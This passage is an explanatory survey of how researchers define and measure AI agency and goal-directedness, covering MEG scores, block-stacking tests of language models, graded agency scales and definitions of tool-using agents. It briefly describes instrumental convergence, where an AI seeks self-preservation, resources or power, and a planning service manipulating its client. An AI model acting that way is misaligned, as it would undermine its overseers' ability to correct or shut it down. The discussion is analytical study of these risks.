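*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. It criticises *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott and Everitt had also worked on, for relying on someone to label certain variables as mechanisms. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without those labels, but the earlier procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

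Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It asks how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. For a single decision with n possible actions,

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

Here a is the action the system takes, and π_β(a) is its probability under the model. The model gives a higher probability to actions with higher expected utility, and β sets the strength of this effect. Every action is equally likely when β is zero, and the best action is nearly certain when β is very large. Choosing the β that best predicts the system's actions allows for clumsy systems as well as competent ones. The model is as random as possible for each level of success, so it adds no other assumptions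 about the system.

Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best β is ln 2, which gives the model the same 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because that is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give such cases a minus sign.

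On this measure, the thermostat scores 0.69 per decision, the highest score possible with two options, if the utility function makes one of its two actions best at every reading and it always takes that action. A chess engine choosing among 30 legal moves could score up to ln 30, or 3.4, per move if one move were always best and the engine always played it. A strong engine would probably score well above zero, but calculating the exact figure would mean working through far too many continuations. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be impractical to compute for large problems.

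They tried it on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where a walker must reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. With one goal square, the best policy scored 37.8. With two, three and four goal squares, the best policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They say the scores fell because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The small rise from three squares to four doesn't fit that explanation.

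The scores changed greatly when the test could search for a utility function instead of using the environment's own rewards. For a policy that followed the best route but made random moves 10% of the time, the score rose from 2.4 to 26.1. With random moves 50% of the time, it rose from 0.20 to 2.9. A system that looks almost aimless when measured against one goal can therefore look strongly goal-directed when measured against another.

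The measure can also give two nearly identical policies very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text, because any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score if producing exactly that output can count as its goal.

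### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A low score on a task could mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and calculate it as

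GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

For example, suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model builds one 17 cm high, but its abilities would allow 18 cm. Its score is 2/3. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

They used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, in four tasks:

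- Information gathering: build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block has a random error of about 10%, but the model can measure as often as it likes.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: work out such a division and build it, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears 20% of the time.
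- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues gave it parts of each task separately. In the first task, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of which two blocks the model would choose if it made errors of that size. The difference between the simulated towers and the ones the model built measures how much ability it left unused.

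They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest but seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task.

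The clearest sign was that every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor tower. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than other models when they also had to work out the arrangement.

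Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so the length of the conversation was not the main reason they fell short of their abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

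The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score doesn't just reflect one task but something about the models. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the tests left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was equally careless on both would seem less able than it is and could score 1. Models may also have been pursuing other goals from their training, such as keeping answers short, which could look like a lack of effort to build the tower.

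*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) follows up the problem of ability with a different experiment. The researchers first tested a language model agent's basic abilities, then altered its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. Changes that left the difficulty the same had little effect on its behaviour, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect it. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity for information about its goal, which none of the DeepMind teams' tests does.

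### What the tests require

The tests give different answers for the thermostat and the chess engine. Some entries below apply a test to a case that its source does not cover.

| Test | Thermostat | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent, unless its design process counts | Agent if it can adapt to new rules, or if its design process counts |
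| MacDermott and colleagues | Up to 0.69 per decision | Probably high, but impractical to calculate |
| Everitt and colleagues | 1, if switching correctly is its only relevant ability | Close to 1, if it searches as well in games as on single positions |

All four tests require a system's actions to have effects. If nothing a system does can change whether it reaches a goal, the goal predicts no particular action, the system has no reason to adapt, MEG is zero, and Everitt and colleagues' formula divides zero by zero. But those effects don't have to influence the system's later inputs. MacDermott and colleagues' mouse makes only one choice, which is enough for a score. The payroll program could therefore score well for paying people correctly, although Franklin and Graesser exclude it because its output doesn't affect what it later senses.

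None of the tests directly requires an explicit plan. AlphaGo's policy network qualifies without searching, and the adapting mouse could have learned which side leads to the reward. The block tasks come closest, because a model has to compare arrangements before it builds one. But the score depends only on the final towers, and Everitt and colleagues warn that poor planning could be mistaken for a lack of goal-directedness.

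The tests don't require a long duration either. Orseau and colleagues get more evidence by watching for longer, but the direct path to the magenta balloon in their example was short. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's events as towards next week's. A tester can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome, though this doesn't show that the system could keep working for a week.

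### The tester's choice of goals and variables

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the mouse's cheese. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as a determined effort to get there. MEG seems to handle this case, because if every policy has the same expected utility, knowing the goal doesn't help predict behavior and the score is zero. A utility function that rewards arriving quickly could give a different score, but that would be a different goal.

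The argument about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tester can distinguish between any two of these goals, for example by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. But one can always describe the goal in more detail, so no finite series of trials will leave exactly one possibility.

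The choice of variables can also change how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. If the graph shows both parts, their procedure finds two agents, one that follows the predictions and one that tries to make them accurate. If the graph omits this detail, it finds a single agent that seeks reward. They regard both graphs as accurate.

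The problem is harder when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best choice depends on what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the work needed to solve such problems the usual way grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Anyone scoring a chess engine against a thinking opponent would face the same difficulty.

Once the tester has made these choices, the answer is no longer a matter of opinion, as with Abel and colleagues' reference frames. A high score shows that the behaviour fits at least one of the goals the tester considered, but a low score may mean only that the tester left out the right one. In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the triangle that turned from the magenta balloon to the green one was clearly an agent if its goal could change along the way, but the same path fitted a device better when they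 required a single goal throughout.

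## Long-term planning and degrees of agency, from 2019

AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent on Orseau and colleagues' test, although it chooses its moves without searching ahead. Writers on the risks of advanced AI had a narrower class of systems in mind. They start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. Only a system that takes distant consequences into account has a reason to pursue these intermediate goals. A thermostat that compares a reading with a setting has no use for money or protection from being unplugged, but a system planning how to run a company for ten years might use both. These writers therefore asked how far ahead a system plans and what it plans for. Both vary by degrees, and most of the writers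 stopped looking for a single line between agents and everything else.

### What counts as a plan

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that even extremely capable AI could take the form of services instead of agents. A service performs a bounded task and finishes. One of his examples is a system that takes in a text and outputs a translation. Translating well might require deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but optimising the system for quality and efficiency would concentrate all of that knowledge on the translation. He contrasts services with agents whose final goals have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future. He thinks such goals are what make self-preservation and resources worth pursuing.

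Drexler counts planning among the services, so it occurs on both sides of his contrast. A planning service could search for ways to build an aircraft, present the options with their projected costs and risks, and leave the choice to its client. The plan has to be explicit so that the client can read it. It may cover decades, but the service finishes when it delivers the plan. Developers give the service an incentive to manipulate the client's decision if they reward it for how things turn out, but not if they reward it for how good each option would be if the client chose it.

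The contrast is harder to apply when someone strings services together. Each session of the language model in the coding system is a bounded task, but the scaffold starts each new session where the last one stopped, so the system works for days towards one result. Drexler accepts that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour among services need further study. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed Drexler's model with him several times, called the ideas important but was sceptical about many of the conclusions.

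In 2020 Ngo gave his own account, in which a system is goal-directed to the extent that it has six abilities:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
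- Coherence: its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change.

A system can have a lot of one ability and very little of another. The chess engine compares millions of sequences of moves, but nothing outside the game affects its choice, so it has planning without scale. It also lacks self-awareness in this sense, since the board it models doesn't contain the computer it runs on. Ngo considers satellite navigation somewhat consequentialist because it reroutes drivers round congestion, but he doubts that a calculator has any of the six abilities. He treats each ability as a spectrum and doesn't claim that the list is complete, so it doesn't give a cut-off between agents and non-agents.

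Ngo thinks a plan can be implicit, unlike Drexler's aircraft design. Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Ngo objects that it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also predicts that a highly capable system would end up planning with an implicit model of the world even if its developers had not built one in. On this view, planning happens inside a system, but its engineers may not have put it there and may have trouble finding it.

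In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith wrote about whether AI systems might seek power, using a more compact condition that he called agentic planning. A system meets it if it makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. This excludes Drexler's planning service, because the client executes the plan, and the two-square vacuum robot, because its one-line rule works well without representing anything. The condition doesn't require a plan to be written down, so it shares Ngo's problem of how to find one. The chess engine plausibly meets the condition, because it plays the moves it has planned on a model of the board. Carlsmith therefore added strategic awareness, which no chess engine has. It requires the system's models to represent what the system would gain from power over people.

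### Three graded schemes

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to give a yes-or-no definition because so many fields define agency differently. They use the word deliberately, to counter the view that developers have full control over how their systems behave. In their account, a system has more agency the more it has of four characteristics, particularly in combination:

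- Underspecification: the degree to which it can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, to make predictions about the distant future, or both.

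Their example is a literature review. Someone who uses a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic. WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, did this to some extent. Planning is on the list partly because it can lead to delayed harms. A system that recommends videos to maximise engagement over months has much more incentive to change what its users like than one that maximises the next click.

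The planning characteristic is worded so loosely that a climate model partly meets it by predicting the distant future, although the model never chooses an action. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which adopts the four properties as loose criteria, words this one more tightly, as constructing plans and executing them step by step. Chan and colleagues also return to treating agency as something a system either has or lacks when they say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but "do not have agency", because the robots affect only the product they are making. Their own scheme, in which agency comes in degrees, would suggest that such robots have a little.

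Also in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues introduced the word "agenticness" for a similar idea in an OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They describe agentic systems as those that take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. They see no clear line between agents and language models like GPT-4, and instead grade systems on four components. Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. Environmental complexity covers how many domains, parties and tools are involved and whether the work takes a long time. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, and independent execution is how reliably it succeeds with little human supervision.

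Planning is not one of the four components of agenticness, and duration, once part of the description, is now only one example of a complex environment. Generality is more prominent than Shavit and colleagues intend. They say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from generality, but they illustrate environmental complexity by ranking a program that plays any board game expertly above one that plays only chess, even though the two might search equally far ahead and need equally little help.

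Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn the approach into numbered levels. Three of their four scales are as follows:

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the person in charge dictates | No goal, so not an agent | No task |
| 1 | Does one automated task | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
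| 2 | Does several tasks while a person stands ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A group of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks but needs human input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does everything itself in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human thought |
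| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also generates goals of its own without limit | All of them |

The remaining scale, efficacy, combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it affects. A constrained effect scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a "mediated" one that the system can influence only through people, and 3 in a physical one. Each step up in the size of the effect adds a point, to a maximum of 5. A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment.

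Adding the two together can give very different systems the same score, so the score alone is little guide to what a system could do. The thermostat is E.3 because it has a small, local and temporary effect on a physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same score to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, when it can control a web browser and send commands to other software. They call the scores heuristics that need further refinement, and nobody who looked at the other three scales would regulate the two systems alike.

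### Effects without senses

Modifying the environment has a place in all three schemes, but perceiving has almost disappeared:

| Scheme | Modifying | Perceiving | Planning | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Directness of impact | Not mentioned | Long-term planning | Decisions or predictions that reach far ahead |
| Shavit and colleagues | Actions that advance goals, with no scale for the size of their effects | Only implied, by adaptability | Not graded separately | An extended period; also part of environmental complexity |
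| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy | In the definition of efficacy but not in its levels | Goal complexity | Not graded |

The schemes also measure modifying in different ways. Directness of impact depends on whether the system affects the world without a human acting in between. A system that advises a government scores low, even if the government always follows its recommendations and the consequences are large, while a program that moves one file without asking scores high. Efficacy also takes the size of the impact into account.

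These schemes concentrate on effects, which makes sense because they are mainly about harm, and a system does harm through what it changes. But poor perception can make the same effects more dangerous. Suppose two coding systems can both delete files, but only one receives error messages. They have the same efficacy, but the one without them could keep deleting files long after something had gone wrong. Shavit and colleagues would probably give that system a lower score for adaptability, making it less agentic, so a casual reader of the scores would worry about it less.

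Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment to measure a system's control. This would make perception count again, because empowerment depends on what a system can later detect. It would also change their scores. The single-message chatbot has zero empowerment, but they rate a similar system, ChatGPT-3.5, at E.2 because its answers can influence what people think and decide.

### Bent's minimum requirements

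Bent agrees that systems can be more or less agent-like, but wants them to qualify first. A system must meet all three of these requirements:

- Environmental impact: its actions alter its environment meaningfully and persistently, in ways that another part of the system or an outside observer can detect or measure.
- Goal-directed behaviour: it serves defined objectives, which may come from people or from the system itself. It adapts its goals to the environment and pursues them by planning and executing several steps.
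- State awareness: it maintains and updates some representation of the environment, which influences its decisions and persists between interactions.

Systems that qualify then receive a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on five scales. Bent illustrates each level with an example.

| Scale | What it grades | Threshold level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Perceiving, understanding and manipulating the surroundings | A factory arm that picks up known parts from set places | A household robot that cooks |
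| Goal-directed behaviour | Forming goals and pursuing them in several steps | An inventory system that rearranges a warehouse as stock changes | A teaching system that sets and revises a student's learning goals |
| Temporal coherence | Consistent operation over time through memory | A smart-home system that remembers recent temperature preferences | A research system that connects new results with failures from months ago |
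| Learning and adaptation | Improving with experience | A document classifier that engineers retrain in batches | A traffic system that applies one district's lessons in another |
| Autonomy | Working without guidance and recovering from errors | A trading program that stops when it meets a known kind of error | A factory controller that devises responses to unprecedented breakdowns |

Perceiving reappears in the environmental interaction scale and in the requirement of state awareness. Persistence also reappears, and it has its own scale.

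The thermostat is not an agent under these requirements, because it has a fixed target and never plans towards a goal. It does measurably change the room's temperature, and it has a little state. At 20 degrees the boiler may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 19.5 or 20.5, so the thermostat has to store which way it last switched. The single-message chatbot falls further short. Bent rules out basic chatbots for lack of environmental impact, and this one also keeps nothing from a message after answering it. It may set out a plan in its reply, but it can't execute one.

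The chess engine plans extensively, but a strict reader would exclude it on two of the three requirements. Its goal of winning is fixed, and it receives the whole position before each move, so it doesn't need to remember anything between moves. The coding system probably meets all three, since it edits the repository, breaks a large request into features and keeps a record of its progress. But that record is a file in the repository, which is part of the environment, so the system passes only if Bent's requirement of state awareness allows a system to store its representation of the environment outside itself.

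Bent's framework requires planning, which makes it stricter than any of the definitions that Franklin and Graesser collected in the 1990s. Bent says the framework builds on characteristics that Russell and Norvig listed in 1995, but the list comes from later editions of their textbook, and their 1995 definition was far less strict. The framework therefore narrows the old meaning of "agent" more than it restores it.

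The requirements also don't quite match how Bent classifies particular systems. Bent excludes static expert systems (programs that apply a fixed set of expert rules) partly because they don't learn, but learning is not one of the requirements. Bent counts a standard robot vacuum as an agent and rates its temporal coherence as intermediate because it stores maps and a cleaning history. But Bent also says that it cannot improve through experience, which puts it below the lowest level of the learning scale.

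### The chess engine and the coding system

The levels in the first four rows below start from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's published scores for AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, two systems similar to those rated here. The remaining ratings apply Chan and colleagues' characteristics, which have no numbered levels.

| Scale | Chess engine | Coding system |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.3 or A.4 |
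| Efficacy | E.1 | E.3 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.2 or G.3 |
| Underspecification | High | High |
| Directness of impact | High, but only within the game | High |
| Goal-directedness | Very high | High |
| Long-term planning | High | High |

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the coding system is at least level with the chess engine on autonomy and ahead on everything else. Chan and colleagues' characteristics don't rank either system consistently above the other. The engine leads on goal-directedness because winning at chess is the kind of quantifiable objective they describe, while a request for a sizeable piece of software is only partly quantifiable, even with a list of tests. Which system ranks higher on planning depends on whether one counts the steps planned or the time over which decisions matter. The engine may work out twenty moves that will all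 take place within the hour, while the coding system may look only a few steps ahead at any time but make decisions on Monday that constrain what it can do on Thursday.

Goal complexity is a poor guide to planning in this sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo at GC.2 and ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3, although the full AlphaGo program searches through long sequences of moves, while ChatGPT-3.5, they say, lacks the reasoning needed to break sufficiently complex requests into subtasks. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher because it can respond sensibly to a range of complicated requests, which is closer to generality than to planning.

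The efficacy scale also has no clear category for the coding system, which changes a repository without a human intermediary. A repository is neither a simulation nor a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude's work mainly in the mediated environment and note that it can also act more directly through software. A system that edits live code for several days without approval always acts directly. If software that people depend on is treated as equivalent to a physical environment, E.3 becomes E.4, the score they give a Waymo self-driving car.

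### Scales or a line

Gradual cases are a reason to prefer scales to a single dividing line. A developer could let the single-message chatbot search the web, then run several searches in a row, then save files, and then act without asking for permission. A single line would make one of these small changes decisive. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case because whether they count as agents depends on details of how people build and deploy them. Scales also let oversight increase with a system's level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

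That suggestion still requires a cut-off, though. Anyone applying a rule that requires continuous monitoring from A.4 upwards has to decide whether the coding system is at A.3 or A.4, and its developer may dispute the decision. But with scales, each rule can have its own cut-off, on the property that matters for it. A rule about irreversible damage could depend on efficacy, and a rule about supervision on autonomy, without anyone having to decide what an agent is.

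A single threshold with several requirements can do worse than this, because a system escapes it by failing just one. Suppose the operator of a coding system erases its records after every job. If a job counts as one interaction, the system no longer keeps state between interactions, so it isn't an agent under Bent's definition, even though it can still delete a company's database during a job. A regulator who relied on the definition would give the operator a reason to erase records that an investigator would want to read afterwards.

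The other use for a line between agents and non-agents is in benchmarks, whose designers have to decide what to test. Bent's own remedy here uses the scales, asking designers to state which dimensions their suite measures and researchers to say which dimensions they are addressing and to what degree. That would have been enough to separate the medical question-answering system from the maze player in Bent's opening example, without deciding whether to call either one an agent.

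Nobody has shown that two people using these scales would give the same system the same ratings. Bent calls the example ratings purely illustrative and says the field still needs quantitative measures, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want shared benchmarks for efficacy. They point to one existing measure for complex goals, the time a human would need for the tasks a system completes reliably. Until the other scales have comparable measures, a yes-or-no question such as "does it keep any record between sessions?" will often be easier to answer than whether a system's autonomy is intermediate or high.

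## Language models that use tools, from 2022

Since 2022, people who build software around language models have mostly defined agents by whether the model's output determines what the program does next, which they can check by reading the program. In the single-message chatbot it doesn't, because the program stops after the model writes a reply. In the coding system it does, because the model's output can make the program open a file, run a test or delete a folder, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

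### One task, step by step

Suppose someone asks the coding system to repair a calendar program that crashes on 29 February.

1. The scaffold assembles the model's input, known as the context. It contains the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the person's request.
2. The model generates an output, in this case a tool call that asks for the calendar's tests to run.
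3. The scaffold runs the tests. The model cannot run anything itself and only produces text in a format that the scaffold recognises.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the context. Here it is an error message that names a file.
5. The model generates a new output from the longer context. It asks to see the file, then to change a line, then to run the tests again, and the scaffold adds each result in turn.
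6. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary reply with no tool call, or when it reaches a limit that the developer chose, such as fifty passes.

OpenAI's *Building agents*, a guide for developers, describes much the same sequence. The developer's own program can run the tools, or OpenAI can run some of them, such as web search, on its servers. A tool can also be a whole computer, in which case the model outputs an instruction to click at some position on the screen and receives a new screenshot as the result.

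Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this loop its usual form. Language models had used tools before, including WebGPT in 2021, but Yao and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning between actions. They start from the reinforcement learning loop and call the agent's history up to step t its context:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. They then enlarge the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of language. They call an item from L a thought. A thought does not affect the environment, so no observation follows it, and all it does is lengthen the context. It is an output that leaves the environment as it was but can change what the system does next.

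"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" (2022) tested a loop of reasoning and acting with Google's PaLM-540B. The model answered questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) and checked claims (Fever). It could search for an article and see its first five sentences, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer.

| Method | HotpotQA, correct | Fever, correct |
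|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Both (ReAct) | 27.4% | 60.9% |

Access to Wikipedia helped the model check claims but not answer HotpotQA questions. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs to find out why. With reasoning only, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures and other reasoning errors for 16%. With ReAct, the shares were 0% and 47%. The model didn't always use the new information it got from acting in a closed loop. In some of the runs with reasoning errors, it repeated the same thought and action until it ran out of steps.

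### Where the four features are

Such a system perceives through tool results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the outcome of running code. But a result counts as perceived only if it reaches the model's context. If the scaffold cuts off a long error log before the line that explains a crash, the system has run the code without perceiving what went wrong.

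Huyen (2025) distinguishes read-only actions, which let an agent perceive its environment, from write actions, which let it modify that environment. Many tools allow both. A database tool can fetch a table or delete it, and an email tool can read or send messages, so a system's permissions are a better guide to what it can change than a list of its tools. A system that only searches, like ReAct on Wikipedia, perceives a lot but modifies almost nothing. It is still in a closed loop, because each query determines what it reads next.

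Planning is harder to identify in these systems. Weng (2023) describes breaking a task into subgoals and reviewing past actions, and many systems keep a written task list. Huyen defines planning more strictly, as considering several paths to the goal, predicting where each would lead and picking the best. Some researchers argue that language models can't do this because they generate text in one direction and can't go back to try another path. Huyen answers that a model can try one action and, if it goes badly, try another. That works for a draft or a file with a saved earlier version, but not for an email already sent. To plan in the sense used here, the model has to work out the consequences before it acts, either in its thoughts or by using other software. In one system that Weng describes, the model translates a problem into a formal language, a conventional planning program solves it,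 and the model translates the solution back.

A model can also produce a sensible sequence of steps by repeating a familiar pattern, without planning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ReAct succeeded in AlfWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, because the prompt included worked examples that closely resembled the task. Neither alternating reasoning with action nor the content of the reasoning explained the success, and replacing words in the examples with synonyms could worsen the results. The examples seem to have worked rather like Rao and Georgeff's library of ready-made plans. Training can put such patterns into the model. Yao and colleagues found that ReAct was the worst of four methods with smaller versions of PaLM, but the best after the models were trained on 3,000 successful runs. These experiments used older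 models, so they don't show how much current ones plan, but they do show that an orderly list of steps is weak evidence of planning.

The model's parameters normally stay the same while it works, so anything the system retains between steps has to be in the context or in something it can look up, such as a file or a database. Weng compares the context to short-term memory and the external store to long-term memory. The context has a maximum length, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a scaffold that condenses earlier material as a session approaches the limit. Details omitted from the condensed version are lost unless the system can find them again.

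### Who controls the next step

In *What is an agent?* (2024), LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, defined an agent as a system in which a language model decides the application's control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order. It acknowledged that this definition includes a program in which a model only picks between two paths, and that most people would not call such a program an agent. It preferred to ask how "agentic" a system is.

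Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, keeps LangChain's definition and grades systems by which of three decisions the model makes: what each step outputs, which step comes next and which steps are available. In a chain of model calls, the model decides only the outputs. In a router it also picks the next step, and in a "state machine" it can also loop back to earlier steps. Systems at the top of the scale build their own tools. For example, a program called Voyager learned skills in the game Minecraft and reused them later.

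Anthropic instead distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code determines how models and tools work together, from agents, in which the model directs the process. Willison (2024), a programmer who collects definitions of agents, praised Anthropic that December for stating a definition and keeping to it.

Some of Anthropic's own examples are hard to place, however. Anthropic classes routing as a workflow, although the model chooses the path. It also classes two other arrangements as workflows, although the models in them control much of what happens next. In one, a central model divides a task into subtasks not fixed in advance. In the other, one model revises a text and a second model judges it, in a loop. The medical system of Kim and colleagues, which routes questions by difficulty, is likewise an agent by LangChain's definition but closer to a workflow by Anthropic's.

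Control over the next step can also mean that the model decides rather than the program's code, as in LangChain's and Anthropic's definitions, or that the system acts without a person, as in OpenAI's short definitions. *Agents*, an OpenAI page of code examples, describes systems that accomplish tasks "independently", and Willison (2025) found the same word in OpenAI's press material that October. A coding system that asks permission before every tool call is under its model's control in LangChain's sense, but it is hardly independent. Willison's complaint that OpenAI's wording was vague has some merit, because the wording would also fit much ordinary software, such as a payroll program that runs on a timer and contains no model.

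In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (September 2025), Willison settled on defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. He had earlier asked people on Twitter for definitions and received 211, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. Willison takes the goal to mean that the loop has a stopping condition. The goal need not come from a person, because one model can set a task for another.

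Other short definitions concentrate on what the system changes. Willison (2025) reports that in June of that year the programmer Solomon Hykes defined an agent as a language model "wrecking its environment in a loop". The statistician Hadley Wickham's definition, reported by parmsam in *What is an Agent?*, requires a tool that reads and a tool that writes. Google's wording is closer to that of the textbooks. Willison (2025) quotes it in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* from a paper by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive.

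The table applies the definitions to the single-message chatbot, a router that sends each customer's message to one of two fixed procedures, and a search assistant that chooses its own queries and then answers. The last two rows give OpenAI's wording as of late 2026. LangChain's and Anthropic's definitions were essentially unchanged by then.

| Definition | Wording | Chatbot | Router | Search assistant |
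|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng, June 2023 | The model "functions as the agent's brain", with planning, memory and tools | No | No | If it also has a lasting memory |
| LangChain, 2024 | "a system that uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, December 2024 | "LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" | No | No | Yes |
| Huyen, January 2025 | "anything that can perceive its environment and act upon that environment" | Probably | Probably | Yes |
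| Google, June 2025 | "perceive their environment, make decisions, and take autonomous actions" | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Willison, September 2025 | "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" | No | No | Yes |
| Wickham, 2025 | "LLMs with a read tool and a write tool" | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, developer guide | Instructions, guardrails and tools "to take action on the user's behalf" | No | Unclear | Unclear |
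| OpenAI, documentation | "can plan and complete tasks using tools" and "maintain context across steps" | No | No | Yes |

Most builders would not call the single-message chatbot an agent, because it has no tools and its model has no next step to choose. OpenAI's guide says that a system that only answers questions can't really be called an agent. Huyen, the exception, says that a system doesn't need external tools to be an agent, and she counts generating text as an action. By her definition, the chatbot qualifies if a reply on a screen acts on the environment. Her own example, ChatGPT, fits more clearly because it can search the web and run code.

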